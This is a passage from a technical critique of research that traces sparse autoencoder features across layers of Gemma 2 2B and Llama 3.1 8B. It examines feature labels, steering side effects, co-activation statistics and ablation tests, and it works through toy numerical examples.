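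The labels don't fit these cosines well. The MLP feature with the high cosine is labeled as being about datasets and classification, and the one with the low cosine as being about physics. It seems more likely that at least one label is wrong or too narrow than that the physics came mainly through the weaker link.

From layer 8 to layer 16, the residual scores are high, the MLP scores are low, and every label mentions particle physics or quarks. This is the most convincing part of the graph because the scores and the labels are both evidence that the feature passed through largely unchanged.

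The next change comes at layer 17, where the MLP score is 0.79 and the residual score is 0.48. The MLP feature's label mentions gauge theories, which describe the forces between particles, and the residual label shifts to gauge bosons, the particles that carry those forces. Laptev and colleagues again conclude that the MLP block added something to an existing feature. The evidence is stronger this time, because the residual predecessor accounts for 23% of the squared length. But the layer 11 label already included the W and Z bosons, which are gauge bosons, so the theme may not be new at layer 17.

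Laptev and colleagues also see a general shift from measurement to theory in the later layers. Four of the five MLP labels from layer 20 to layer 24 fit this pattern, but the one at layer 21 is about data or performance metrics, and the residual label at layer 25 refers to measurements again.

Reading the graph by hand suggests specific hypotheses to test, but the cosine similarities alone can't show whether they are true. If the MLP feature at layer 7 supplies most of the new feature, removing it should weaken the new feature much more than removing the dark matter feature would.

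### How much the physics labels can support

Some labels look too specific. The dark matter feature at layer 6 is active on 1.25% of the tokens Neuronpedia sampled, about eleven times the rate for the London feature discussed below. Text about dark matter is surely rarer than that, so the feature probably responds to a wider range of scientific text.

The graph links the layer 6 feature about dark matter to a layer 5 feature about mathematical notation, even though layer 5 also has a dark matter feature, according to Neuronpedia. Either the feature with the closest direction was the wrong match, or the labels are misleading.

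A chain could also stay on topic by luck. These dictionaries contain many features with particle physics labels, so a chain that jumped between unrelated physics features would look just as coherent. At layer 1, Neuronpedia lists one feature for measurements and concepts in particle physics and another whose entry mentions particle physics experiments, but neither is in the graph. Layers 12 and 23 also have features outside the graph whose labels would fit the lineage.

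*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reanalysed a large public set of labels written by human experts and found that 82.1% of the features shared a description with another feature. To address this, it proposes scoring labels by how well they tell features apart.

Small changes in the wording of labels between layers also mean little. Neuronpedia has labels from three language models for the graph's feature at layer 22: particle physics and theoretical frameworks, physics beyond the Standard Model, and Standard Model mixing. These differ from one another about as much as the labels of neighbouring layers do.

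Neuronpedia also lists the output tokens that each decoder direction promotes most. The feature at layer 22 promotes "mixing" and "Standard". The one at layer 23 promotes both of these and "flavour", the physicists' word for types of quark. These tokens support the physics reading of both features without relying on a machine-written label. They are weaker evidence for the link between the features, because similar decoder directions will promote similar tokens anyway.

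### London and the fashion shows

The London graph is meant to explain a side effect of steering. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) steered Gemma 2 2B towards nine topics by adding vectors to the residual stream at layer 12. When the steering towards London was too strong, the model wrote almost entirely about fashion shows and art exhibitions in the city.

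Laptev and colleagues built a graph from feature 14455 at layer 12, labeled as being about London, and found features with labels about fashion in the first half of the model. They concluded that the London feature carries the meaning of its predecessors. They also noted features about conferences at layers 17 and 18, which they connected to shows and exhibitions.

However, the fashion text came from a vector that Chalnev and colleagues had designed to activate the London feature with few side effects, not from the feature's decoder direction. To build it, they steered the model with 50,000 different vectors, measured which features were active in the resulting text, and fitted a linear model to the results. The vector worked best at a strength of 100, and above 160 the text collapsed into fashion and exhibitions.

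When Chalnev and colleagues steered with the London feature's own decoder direction, the model didn't mention London even at high strengths. The direction's best score, which combines topic and coherence on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.006, compared with 0.538 for the constructed vector. The four sample texts they give for the decoder direction don't mention fashion either. The flow graph therefore traces the origins of the decoder direction to explain the effects of the constructed vector. The constructed vector is designed to produce text that activates feature 14455, but showing that the two directions share origins would need separate evidence.

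There are simpler explanations. A lot of writing about London covers fashion and galleries, so a model that can write only about London might end up writing about those subjects. The method also subtracts a common component from every vector. Steering with the negative of that component alone increased the number of proper nouns, and two of the four samples are about a music video and a film. Subtracting the component may also have pushed the London text towards arts coverage.

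Laptev and colleagues also knew about the fashion text before they read the graph. The London feature has twelve residual ancestors, one at each layer from 0 to 11. If each label independently had a 5% chance of seeming relevant to a given side effect, the chance that at least one would seem relevant would be $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or about 46%. Several fashion labels in a row are stronger evidence than one, but neighbouring features resemble each other by construction, so their labels aren't separate confirmations.

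A different problem appears in the later half of the graph, where the chain shifts to conferences at layer 17 even though the dictionaries still represent London at layer 20. According to Neuronpedia, the layer 17 feature promotes "conferences", "Conf" and "Fees", which sounds more like professional meetings than fashion shows. Layer 20 has a feature that is clearly about London. All three of its Neuronpedia labels mention the city, and the tokens it promotes most are forms of the name in several languages.

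Gaps in the dictionaries might explain the ancestors related to fashion. Neuronpedia lists a feature for mentions of London at layer 3 of the larger Gemma 2 9B, but Chalnev and colleagues found no feature active only on London at layer 12 in the dictionary they used. If the early dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B have similar gaps, the search would still return the closest direction available, even if it represented something unrelated.

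### Weddings and official meetings

The third graph starts from feature 4230 at layer 12, which is about weddings and marriage ceremonies. The feature's ancestors have labels about official meetings and agreements. Laptev and colleagues found that steering with this feature produced many words about ceremonies, and suggested that the ceremonial aspect came from the official one.

Anyone could have predicted this result from the feature itself, without building a graph. The feature's label includes ceremonies, and Neuronpedia lists "ceremony" as the token it promotes most, ahead of "wedding".

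Chalnev and colleagues measured which features became more active in text steered with the same wedding feature. The ten with the largest increases included features about wedding invitations, marriage, family visits, famous couples and social events. None were about official meetings or agreements, which might have appeared if the early ancestors shaped the effects of steering.

Another reason for caution is that a graph built from cosines could miss features that matter for steering, as an informal comparison by Chalnev and colleagues suggests. Using the earlier Gemma 1 2B, they started from a wedding feature and looked for features with similar decoder directions and for features with similar steering effects. Both methods found marriage, husband and wife. The first also found parents and siblings, while the second also found invitations, venues, photography and the bride and groom. They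 chose these features by judgement.

Side effects can also come from what usually follows a concept in text. One feature in Gemma 2 2B is active on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", and steering with it makes the model write the digits of years. A year often follows the month in a date, which explains this effect without reference to the feature's ancestors.

### When labels and behaviour disagree

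*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, treats a feature description as a hypothesis that needs testing. It distinguishes descriptions of what activates a feature from descriptions of what the feature contributes to the output. Labels based on activating text describe what activates the feature, so they can be accurate and still predict the effects of steering badly.

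Labels can also be wrong about what activates a feature. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) tested features from Llama Scope on short texts. One feature at layer 18 responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. Another at layer 29 also had a label about coffee, but it activated on "coffin" too. Suppressing it in a sentence about a funeral made the model avoid "coffin" and write words such as "casket" instead. The layer 29 feature evidently responds to the spelling the two words share. If a flow graph linked these two features, their labels would make them look like a perfect match.

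Checking a label is difficult. *FADE* (2025) was written partly because the field had no widely accepted measure of description quality. It includes evaluated descriptions for some Gemma Scope features.

### A fair test

A better test would start from a few hundred randomly chosen features, with the cut-offs fixed in advance. For each feature, researchers would build the real lineage and a control chain that starts at the same feature. Random controls would be too easy to beat, since almost any chain of physics features looks more coherent than a random one. Some controls should use the second- to tenth-best match at each hop, and others should use random features that have similar labels and are active about equally often.

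A judge would then see the two sets of labels, without feature numbers or cosines, and pick the chain that better preserves or develops the starting concept. With 200 pairs, guessing would give 50% with a standard error of about 3.5 points, so 60% would be unlikely to be due to chance. The judge could also mark the layer where the meaning changes most. If those layers matched the drops in residual score more often in real chains than in controls, the readings of layers 7 and 17 would be more credible. Blinded judging would also suit other kinds of link, such as those between the dictionaries that Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) train in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* so that one layer's features predict the next layer's.

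For steering, two forecasters would have to write down the side effects they expect before the text is generated. One would see only the starting feature's label and the tokens it promotes, while the other would also see the labels of its ancestors. A judge who doesn't know which forecaster wrote which prediction could then score them the same way *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) checks a feature description, using text generated while amplifying the feature and text generated while amplifying two random features.

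The graph would help predict steering only if the second forecaster did better. For London, the second forecaster would presumably predict text about fashion when the experimenter adds feature 14455's decoder direction, but the samples from Chalnev and colleagues suggest that this prediction would fail.

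## Whether linked features fire on the same tokens

A flow graph's links come from decoder weights alone, so two linked features might never be active together. To check, Laptev and colleagues ran Gemma 2 2B on ordinary text and recorded which matched predecessors were active whenever a feature fired. Similarity scores were related to joint firing, but features often fired when none of their matched predecessors did. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that similar directions are a good proxy for correlated activations.

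### Eight groups of features

Laptev and colleagues took 250 random texts from each of four datasets (general web pages, short synthetic stories, mathematical writing and Python code) and five random tokens from each text, 5,000 tokens in total. At every layer, they listed the residual features active on each token and looked up each feature's closest match in the previous residual stream, the MLP output and the attention output.

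Each of these three predecessors can be active or inactive, which gives eight groups. A feature belongs to "From MLP", for instance, if only its MLP predecessor is active, to "From RES & MLP" if its residual and MLP predecessors are both active, and to "From nowhere" if no predecessor is active. Laptev and colleagues suspect that groups with only module predecessors contain mainly newborn features, and that groups combining the residual stream with a module contain mainly processed ones.

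"From nowhere" was the largest group. Laptev and colleagues suggest that some features fire sporadically or that the matching picked the wrong predecessor. A predecessor may also have been present but just below its JumpReLU threshold.

A separate experiment counted a predecessor as active if any of the five closest matches was active, which produced many more active predecessors. Using only the single best match therefore probably misses some real predecessors, although checking five candidates also makes it more likely that one is active by coincidence.

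### How well the scores predict the groups

Laptev and colleagues then asked whether the groups differ in their similarity scores. If the scores work as intended, features with an active MLP predecessor should have a higher $s^{(M)}$ than features without one. Two groups that both have an active MLP predecessor, or both lack one, should have about the same $s^{(M)}$.

They compared every pair of groups with a Mann-Whitney U test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than in the other. They ran the tests separately for each layer and dataset and counted how often $p$ fell below 0.001. Eight groups form 28 pairs, so across 26 layers and four datasets there are up to 2,912 tests for each score.

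The clearest published example compares the groups "From MLP" and "From MLP & ATT". These groups differ only in the attention predecessor, and $s^{(A)}$ differed in 100% of the tests, as expected. But $s^{(R)}$ also differed in 67% and $s^{(M)}$ in 72%, though neither should have differed much.

Large samples may explain part of this. With 1,000 observations in each group, a Mann-Whitney test reaches $p < 0.001$ if a random member of one group outscores a random member of the other about 54% of the time, only slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. A feature's scores come from its weights, so they are the same on every token. If the tests counted each firing separately, a feature that fired 200 times would contribute the same scores 200 times, and the $p$-values would be too small.

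It would be more informative to report how often the matched predecessor is active when the target fires, at each level of cosine similarity, next to the rate for an unrelated feature that fires equally often. A predecessor that fires on 20% of all tokens will be active for about 20% of a target's firings even if the two are unrelated.

### One feature, several groups

The same feature can fall into different groups on different tokens. Features in "From ATT" had a 0.45 probability of also appearing in "From RES & ATT", and features from the other groups often appeared in "From nowhere" as well. The categories in the previous sections (translated, processed, newborn) depend only on weights, so they don't change from token to token. A feature classified as newborn by its scores may still have an active residual predecessor in some contexts.

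This makes sense if a model can arrive at the same concept in several ways. A feature for London could fire on the word "London" because the concept is already in the residual stream, and on "the city" because attention has brought it from an earlier sentence. A flow graph links the feature to the same earlier features in both cases.

Laptev and colleagues say researchers need to estimate the most probable groups for each feature. Their sample of 5,000 tokens is too small for that. The London feature from the previous section is active on roughly 0.11% of the tokens Neuronpedia sampled, and at that rate it would fire about six times in their sample.

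### Changes with depth, in Gemma and Llama

The mix of groups changes through the network, and Laptev and colleagues divide Gemma's layers into three ranges. They repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B with the Llama Scope dictionaries and found a similar division.

| Range | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Pattern described for Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Layers 0–5 | Layers 0–8 | Mostly uncertain origins |
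| Middle | Layers 6–15 | Layers 9–16 | Fairly stable mix |
| Late | Layers 16–25 | Layers 17–31 | "From RES" grows; "From MLP" shrinks after layer 18 |

They take this to mean that concepts form early and that later layers create fewer new features. One-to-one matching also worked worst in the early layers, so the uncertain origins of features there may partly reflect bad matches. Results differed between datasets mostly in the later layers, so the pattern there depends somewhat on the text.

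Laptev and colleagues compare the ranges with earlier work on neurons, which divided models into three ranges with boundaries at 20% and 60% of their depth. Gemma's boundaries are close to these, at 23% and 62%, while Llama's are further away, at 28% and 53%. Three broad ranges with movable boundaries can fit many curves, so the growth of "From RES" in the later layers of both models is more convincing than the match between ranges.

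The main difference between the models is that groups with an active attention predecessor were rare in Gemma but common in Llama. The eight groups were also more even in size in Llama. One passage of the paper suggests that attention groups are rare in both models, but this is hard to reconcile with the Llama totals. Laptev and colleagues distrust their own attention dictionaries and expect the Llama results to be more accurate.

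If they are right, the error affects more than the attention groups. When a Gemma feature has both residual and attention predecessors active but the dictionary misses the attention one, the feature is counted in "From RES" and looks translated. When attention alone created the feature, the same miss puts it in "From nowhere". The shares of all eight groups in Gemma are therefore uncertain, and the size of "From nowhere" may be partly an artefact.

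The Llama results have their own weakness, because the groups were slightly harder to tell apart by their similarity scores. Laptev and colleagues suggest that the architecture or training with TopK might be responsible. Retraining Gemma's attention dictionaries and repeating the count would show how much of the difference comes from the dictionaries.

### A graph built from activations

Another way to link features is to check whether they fire on the same tokens, without using the weights. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues did this for GPT-2 Small in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024). They used existing residual stream dictionaries with 24,576 features at each of 12 layers and ran the model on 10 million tokens. They compared every pair of features from adjacent layers, more than 6 billion pairs.

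They used four measures. Suppose an earlier feature fires on 100 tokens, a later feature fires on 50, and the two fire together on 40.

| Measure | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | How closely the two activation strengths follow a straight line | Depends on the strengths |
| Jaccard similarity | Joint firings as a share of tokens where at least one fires | 40/110 = 0.36 |
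| Sufficiency | How often the later feature fires when the earlier one does | 40/100 = 0.40 |
| Necessity | How often the earlier feature fires when the later one does | 40/50 = 0.80 |

For the last three measures, a feature counts as firing only if it reaches at least 20% of its maximum activation. The experiment by Laptev and colleagues is closest to necessity, since they start from an active later feature and look for its predecessors. They don't measure anything like sufficiency, so their results don't account for tokens on which a predecessor fires and the later feature doesn't.

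Balcells and colleagues count a feature as passed through if its Pearson correlation with some feature in the next layer is at least 0.95. By this standard, more than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and the share rose to 80% in the later layers. One chain of features about panic did persist, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 between each feature at layers 0 to 5 and its successor.

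This seems to contradict the results for Gemma, where later layers appeared to create fewer new features. Different definitions of a new feature explain at least some of the conflict. If a feature's best predecessor has a correlation of 0.8 with it, Balcells and colleagues count the feature as new, while Laptev and colleagues count it as coming from the residual stream whenever the predecessor is active. Features in later layers might have active predecessors but match their activation strengths less closely. GPT-2 Small also has fewer than half as many layers as Gemma 2 2B, so each layer may do a larger share of the computation.

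A person chose the cut-off of 0.95 by reading pairs of labels written by GPT-3.5 and adjusting the threshold until the two features in a pair seemed equivalent. This is much stricter than the 0.5 that *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) accepts when it matches features between training checkpoints. At a correlation of 0.95, one feature explains about 90% of the variance in the other, compared with 25% at 0.5. Any figure for how many features persist depends heavily on the cut-off.

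A feature might also seem to disappear because the next dictionary has no entry for it. Balcells and colleagues looked for the missing features in the part of the stream that the next dictionary failed to reconstruct, and found no sign of them. They think these features may have split or merged with others.

### Combined and specialised features

A chain of single best matches can't show two features combining into one, but checking whether each is necessary or sufficient for a later feature to fire can suggest it. At layer 2 of GPT-2, a feature for Estonia almost never fired unless two features at layer 1 were active, one for the Baltic region and one for place names, especially in Estonia. Balcells and colleagues compare this to an AND gate. They also found pairs similar to OR gates, such as two features for names containing "Life", either of which was almost always enough for a later "Life"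 feature to fire.

High necessity alone doesn't show that the later feature acts as an AND gate. If each earlier feature is active for 99% of the later feature's firings, both must be active for at least 98% of them. But the two earlier features might also fire together on many tokens where the later one does not, and an AND gate would fire on those tokens too. Establishing an OR gate also requires checking whether the later feature ever fires when neither earlier feature does.

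Other features became more specialised. A feature at layer 2 responded to the word "evidence" in legal, economic and scientific text, while a related one at layer 4 responded mainly to evidence in court. Balcells and colleagues found such cases with an algorithm that divides the graph into densely connected communities. They give examples of gates and specialisation but don't estimate how common either is.

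Their graph can also reveal bad labels. GPT-3.5 labeled one feature as padding or cushioning, but the feature's closest match, with a correlation of 0.99, had a label about flat objects. The first feature actually responds to the words "pad" and "pads". Because the graph doesn't depend on labels, it could help check the kind of lineage that Laptev and colleagues read by hand.

Balcells and colleagues tried cosine similarity between decoder directions but dropped it after unpromising early results. They thought combining it with activation statistics might work better than either alone.

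### Features as distributions

Cao and colleagues link features by activation differently. They represent each feature by the 500 tokens on which it is most active, giving more weight to tokens where it is stronger. To compare features from two layers, they take the model's hidden states for both sets of tokens at the same layer. They then compute the Wasserstein distance between the features, which is the least total movement needed to turn one weighted set of hidden states into the other.

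For example, suppose hidden states were single numbers. One feature has 75% of its weight at 0 and 25% at 4, while the other has 50% at each of 0 and 1. The plan with the least total movement leaves 50% at 0, moves 25% from 0 to 1 and moves 25% from 4 to 1. The distance is therefore $0.25 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 3 = 1$.

Linked features don't have to fire on the same tokens. The distance between two features can be small if they fire on different sentences with similar hidden states. The method measures whether features respond to similar contexts, and features that do usually, but not always, fire together.

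Cao and colleagues tested it in the comparison described earlier, in which a language model judged 100 pairs of feature descriptions. They also tested a simpler version that replaces each distribution with its weighted average. The table shows the percentage of pairs the model rated similar.

| Layers | Full distribution | Average hidden state | Decoder cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 residual stream, 5 and 6 | 68.2 | 66.4 | 66.2 |
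| GPT-2 residual stream, 5 and 11 | 23.2 | 22.4 | 20.0 |
| GPT-2 residual stream, 0 and 11 | 17.2 | 19.6 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B MLP outputs, 12 and 13 | 58.6 | 55.2 | 20.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B MLP outputs, 12 and 25 | 33.6 | 39.6 | 10.0 |

Most of the improvement comes from using hidden states, since the simple average does about as well as the full distribution and beats it in two rows. The gains are large for Gemma's MLP outputs, which a flow graph never links to each other. The gain over decoder cosine is only 2 points between neighbouring layers of GPT-2's residual stream, the case most like a flow graph.

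The test also favours methods based on activating text, because the judge's descriptions come from activating text too. When Cao and colleagues substituted matched features into the model instead, the methods scored almost the same. In Gemma's layers 12 and 13, explained variance was 0.7196 with their method and 0.7181 with decoder cosine.

Cao and colleagues used addition to test the matches without relying on descriptions. They plotted how strongly each feature fired on 100 sums of two single-digit numbers, so that a feature for "the first number is 5" appeared as a single row. Ten volunteers compared the plots without knowing which method had chosen each match, and preferred the new method's matches by a wide margin. But all the features came from one MLP layer, so the result provides little evidence about lineages.

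The same distance can group features with similar roles into "supernodes". Cao and colleagues used it to compress feature circuits, which are graphs of the features that matter for a particular prediction. They reduced circuits of 50 features to 5 supernodes and circuits of 200 to 20. A language model then described each supernode from some of its members and tried to pick out the remaining members from a mixed set. About half the features in each set belonged to the supernode, so guessing would score roughly 0.5.

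| Circuit | Full distribution | Decoder cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 50 features | 0.605 | 0.519 |
| GPT-2, 50 features | 0.688 | 0.690 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 200 features | 0.640 | 0.552 |
| GPT-2, 200 features | 0.737 | 0.718 |

Supernodes could make flow graphs easier to read. Nine successive features about particle physics might become one node, so the remaining nodes would mark the layers where the meaning changes. The features in such a supernode respond to similar text, but that doesn't mean one activates the next.

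### A model in which almost nothing matches

Decoder similarity between adjacent layers can also be very low. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) studied Geneformer, a transformer that processes the genes active in a single cell much as a language model processes words. Only 2% to 3% of its features had a match in the adjacent layer with a decoder cosine above 0.7. Of the 4,608 features at layer 0, 114 had a match at layer 1, 67 at layer 4 and 10 at layer 8.

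Kendiukhov compared layers five or six apart and found that 97.4% to 99.8% of features had at least one strong partner in the later layer. Two features are strong partners if their pointwise mutual information is above 3, which means they fired together more than $2^3 = 8$ times as often as chance would predict.

A feature can easily have one strong partner among thousands of candidates, especially if it fires rarely. Kendiukhov used 500,000 gene positions for this comparison. If two unrelated features each fire on 50 of them, the expected number of joint firings is 0.005. A single joint firing is 200 times that, which gives a pointwise mutual information of 7.6. The definition sets no minimum number of joint firings, so some of these partners may be accidental. Other pairs may fire together simply because both features respond to the same genes.

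The threshold explains some of the contrast with language models. Laptev and colleagues used a residual cut-off of 0.5 for steering, and many features that fail at 0.7 could still belong to a flow graph at that cut-off. Counting the Gemma Scope features above 0.7 would give a direct comparison and require only the published weights.

The dictionaries may matter even more. Kendiukhov trained each Geneformer dictionary on a million positions from a single cell line, with five passes over the data, while Cao and colleagues used 500 million tokens for each of their GPT-2 dictionaries. The Geneformer dictionaries have four features per dimension of the stream, compared with about seven in the Gemma dictionaries and 32 in those Balcells and colleagues used. A small or poorly trained dictionary may learn different directions each time, even when the activations barely change.

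If each layer independently kept 2.5% of the previous layer's features, about three features from layer 0 would still have a match at layer 2, but 93 did. This suggests that a small group of directions persists across several layers, while nearly all the others have no match even one layer later. A slow rotation of the residual stream would more likely produce many matches at first and then a steady decline.

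Either Geneformer replaces most of its features at every layer, as Kendiukhov believes, or the dictionaries agree on only a few directions. Training two dictionaries on the same layer from different starting weights would help decide. If only a few percent of their features matched, we could infer little about Geneformer from the low match rate between layers. If most matched, Geneformer replacing its features would be the likelier explanation. The persistent features may be unusual, since only 3.7% of those lasting four to ten layers corresponded to known biology, compared with 59.6% of the short-lived ones.

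### Why joint firing is weak evidence of causation

The residual stream changes gradually, so it correlates with itself from one layer to the next. Suppose the stream's component along some direction varies between tokens with a standard deviation of 1, and each layer adds unrelated variation with a standard deviation of 0.5. The correlation between the component before and after $n$ layers is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 0.25\,n}}$$

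This gives 0.89 after one layer and 0.71 after four, even if no module reads that direction. Features that detect the direction at different layers will often fire together simply because the stream carries it forward. This causal connection is real but very simple, and it would exist for any direction. Kaneko and colleagues include an identity control when predicting the next layer's features, which helps separate learned links from this persistence.

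Features can also fire together because of a common cause. A token such as "quark" may activate one feature for physics and another for technical vocabulary without either causing the other. Balcells and colleagues acknowledge that correlated features could fire through unrelated mechanisms, although they think it more plausible that the earlier feature helps cause the later one. In their ablation tests, correlation was only weakly related to causal effect.

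Even together, high similarity and perfect joint firing don't show that the later feature depends on the earlier one. Suppose the token "quark" always adds the vector $(3, 3)$ to the residual stream and other tokens add nothing. An earlier feature has the decoder direction $(1, 0)$ and an activation of 3 on "quark". A later feature has the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ for both its encoder and its decoder, with a threshold of 2. Their decoder cosine is 0.6, above the cut-off for a residual link, and they always fire together. On "quark", the later feature has an activation of $0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 3 = 4.2$. Subtracting the earlier feature's contribution leaves $(0, 3)$, which gives the later feature an activation of 2.4, so it still fires.

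## What happens when a matched predecessor is removed

In the quark example, the later feature kept firing after the earlier one was removed. Laptev and colleagues ran this kind of test on real features in Gemma 2 2B. They ablated a target feature's matched predecessors and checked whether the target still fired. Removing the closest match was much better at stopping the target from firing than removing a random near match. But targets with several active predecessors usually kept firing until all of them were removed, and many kept firing even then.

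These results are the paper's most direct evidence that the links in a flow graph are causal. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because subtracting a direction from the residual stream automatically lowers the activation of any feature that detects a similar direction.

### The experiment

Laptev and colleagues took 35 texts from FineWeb, a dataset of general web pages, and picked five random tokens from each. At layers 6, 12 and 18, they sampled up to 25 active residual features per token. This gave them 13,106 targets, out of a possible 13,125 (35 × 5 × 3 × 25).

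The targets fell into the same eight groups as before. Those in "From nowhere" had no active predecessor to remove, so the experiment left them out. For the rest, it set $r = 0$ in the rescaling formula, which subtracts $av$, the predecessor's activation $a$ times its decoder direction $v$. The model then computed the rest of the forward pass as usual.

Two metrics describe the outcome. The deactivation rate is the number of targets that stopped firing divided by the number that had an active predecessor. The activation change is

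$$1 - \frac{z_{\text{new}}}{z_{\text{old}}}$$

where $z$ is the target's activation. A target that falls from 4 to 3 has an activation change of 0.25, and one that stops firing has a change of 1.

The experiment compared four ways of choosing the predecessor:

| Choice | What the experiment removes |
|---|---|
| Permutation | The target's partner under one-to-one matching |
| Top 1 | The feature with the highest decoder cosine |
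| Top 5 | The five features with the highest cosines |
| Random | One feature drawn at random from those five |

The experiment excludes layers 0 to 5, where matching is least reliable. The targets come from only 175 tokens, so they are far from independent. If the effective sample size were 175, a rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

### Which removals worked

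The random choice turned off targets much less often than top 1 did. Laptev and colleagues conclude that the closest direction is informative about causal dependence. The comparison is fairly demanding, since the random draw picks the closest match one time in five and another close match the rest of the time. However, each method counts only the targets whose chosen predecessor was active, so the two rates describe partly different targets. Testing both removals on the same targets would give a cleaner comparison.

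For MLP and attention predecessors, top 5 had about the same success rate as top 1. But the top 5 rule finds many more targets with an active predecessor, so it can turn off more targets at the same rate. For example, if top 1 turns off 50 of 100 such targets and top 5 turns off 75 of 150, both rates are 50%. The rates differed mainly when a target had both a residual and a module predecessor, which Laptev and colleagues take as a sign that they may be missing other kinds of causal relation.

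Residual predecessors had the most influence overall. When a target also had an active module predecessor, removing the residual one turned off the module predecessor about as often as it turned off the target. In most cases, though, the target stopped firing only after all its predecessors were removed.

Even removing every predecessor often failed to stop the target from firing. In many cases, the target was about as likely to keep firing and join the "From nowhere" group as it was to stop. Laptev and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses some causes, which they suggest could include information from other tokens, other features or much earlier layers.

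After an MLP predecessor was removed, a target sometimes gained a new predecessor in the attention output of the same layer. This should be impossible, because attention finishes before the MLP block starts. Laptev and colleagues call the result unexpected and attribute it to sporadic behaviour. Rounding differences between the two runs could push a feature across its threshold, or the code could contain a mistake. Since the true rate of such changes is zero, counting them would help estimate how noisy the experiment is.

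### What the subtraction does by itself

The following derivation, which is not in the paper, uses only the equations for the residual stream and the SAE to show how much of the outcome comes from geometry.

Let the target have encoder direction $w$, encoder bias $b$ and threshold $\theta$. Its pre-activation, the value before JumpReLU, is

$$y = w \cdot R_L + b$$

The target fires if $y$ is above $\theta$, and its activation is then $y$ itself.

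Suppose the predecessor is an MLP feature. Lieberum and colleagues trained their MLP dictionaries on the output after Gemma 2 has normalised it, so subtracting $av$ from the MLP output subtracts exactly $av$ from $R_L$. The new pre-activation is

$$y' = y - a\,(w \cdot v)$$

The target stops firing if $a\,(w \cdot v)$ is at least $y - \theta$. The MLP block is the last module in the layer, so no other part of the layer responds to the removal. Anyone could therefore calculate the result of every MLP removal from one ordinary forward pass and the published weights.

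The product $w \cdot v$ measures how strongly the target's encoder responds to the predecessor's output, much like the virtual weights that Elhage and colleagues described. The match is defined by a different quantity, the cosine between the two features' decoder directions. But Lieberum and colleagues started each encoder as a copy of its decoder before training them separately, and Liu and Deng found that the encoder and decoder directions still agree closely in Gemma 2. If $w$ is roughly $c$ times the target's decoder direction, then $w \cdot v$ is roughly $c$ times the decoder cosine. Top 1 should therefore beat a random choice from the top five even if a flow graph captured nothing about the model's computation beyond the overlap between directions.

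A successful MLP removal shows that, on that token, the MLP block wrote along $v$ and the target would not have fired without that contribution. But the flow graph's prediction was unlikely to fail, because the method chose the predecessor for its overlap with the target.

### A numerical case

In the earlier toy graph, the stream after layer 1 is $(0, 4, 3)$, with 4 units along the residual feature $u = (0, 1, 0)$ and 3 along the MLP feature $m = (0, 0, 1)$. Suppose the target $p$ has $(0, 0.8, 0.6)$ as both its encoder and its decoder, with no bias and a threshold of 2. Its pre-activation is then $0.8 \times 4 + 0.6 \times 3 = 5$.

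| Removed | Activation $a$ | $w \cdot v$ | Drop | New pre-activation | Outcome at a threshold of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP feature $m$ | 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 3.2 | Still fires; activation change 0.36 |
| Residual feature $u$ | 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 1.8 | Stops firing |
| Both | | | 5.0 | 0 | Stops firing |

For $u$, the table includes only the direct effect and ignores any response by the attention or MLP block.

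This example reproduces three patterns from the experiment. The residual predecessor matters more because it has the higher activation and the higher cosine. Laptev and colleagues attribute the influence of residual predecessors to the stream's role as the model's main communication channel, but the size of the contribution removed might alone account for much of it. Lieberum and colleagues note that a single module's output is typically a small fraction of the stream, so removing a module feature usually subtracts less.

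The example also shows why turning off a target can require removing all its predecessors. With a threshold of 1 instead of 2, removing $u$ would leave $p$ firing at 1.8, and only removing both predecessors would turn it off. A small change in the threshold can therefore determine whether the residual predecessor is necessary or either predecessor is sufficient.

Third, Laptev and colleagues found that removing a predecessor lowered the target's activation more when that predecessor was the only active one. They see this as a possible sign that combined groups behave like circuits, but addition alone is enough to produce the pattern. If $m$ were the only contributor, the pre-activation would be 1.8 and removing $m$ would take away all of it, compared with 36% when $u$ also contributes.

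### Where the rest of the layer can respond

The test is more informative for residual and attention predecessors, because the model then recomputes some modules before anyone reads the target.

| Predecessor removed from | Modules recomputed before the target |
|---|---|
| Previous residual stream, $R_{L-1}$ | Attention and MLP |
| Attention output, $A_L$ | MLP |
| MLP output, $M_L$ | None |

For a residual predecessor, the change in the target's pre-activation is

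$$y' - y = -a\,(w \cdot v) + w \cdot (\Delta A_L + \Delta M_L)$$

where $\Delta A_L$ and $\Delta M_L$ are the changes in the two module outputs. The first term is the direct effect and follows from the weights and the predecessor's activation. The second term is what the model does in response. If it is negative, the modules normally reinforce the predecessor's effect on the target. If it is positive, they make up for some of the loss. The published rates combine the two terms, but a researcher could separate them by subtracting the calculated direct effect from the observed change.

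One result already provides evidence about the second term. When removing a residual predecessor also turned off a matched MLP feature, the effect must have passed through the MLP block's weights, either directly or after passing through attention. Direct subtraction can't explain it, because the MLP dictionary is applied only to the MLP block's output. This is better evidence of a computational link than a deactivated target. It would be even stronger if removing an unrelated feature of the same size rarely turned off the same MLP feature.

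Gemma 2's normalisation could also hide a real dependence. Suppose removing the predecessor halves every entry of the raw MLP output. The normalisation at the end of the block divides by the vector's overall size, so the normalised output stays the same. In this extreme case, $\Delta M_L$ is zero even though the raw output depended heavily on the predecessor. Changes in the output's direction would still affect $\Delta M_L$.

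### Weakening or reversing a predecessor

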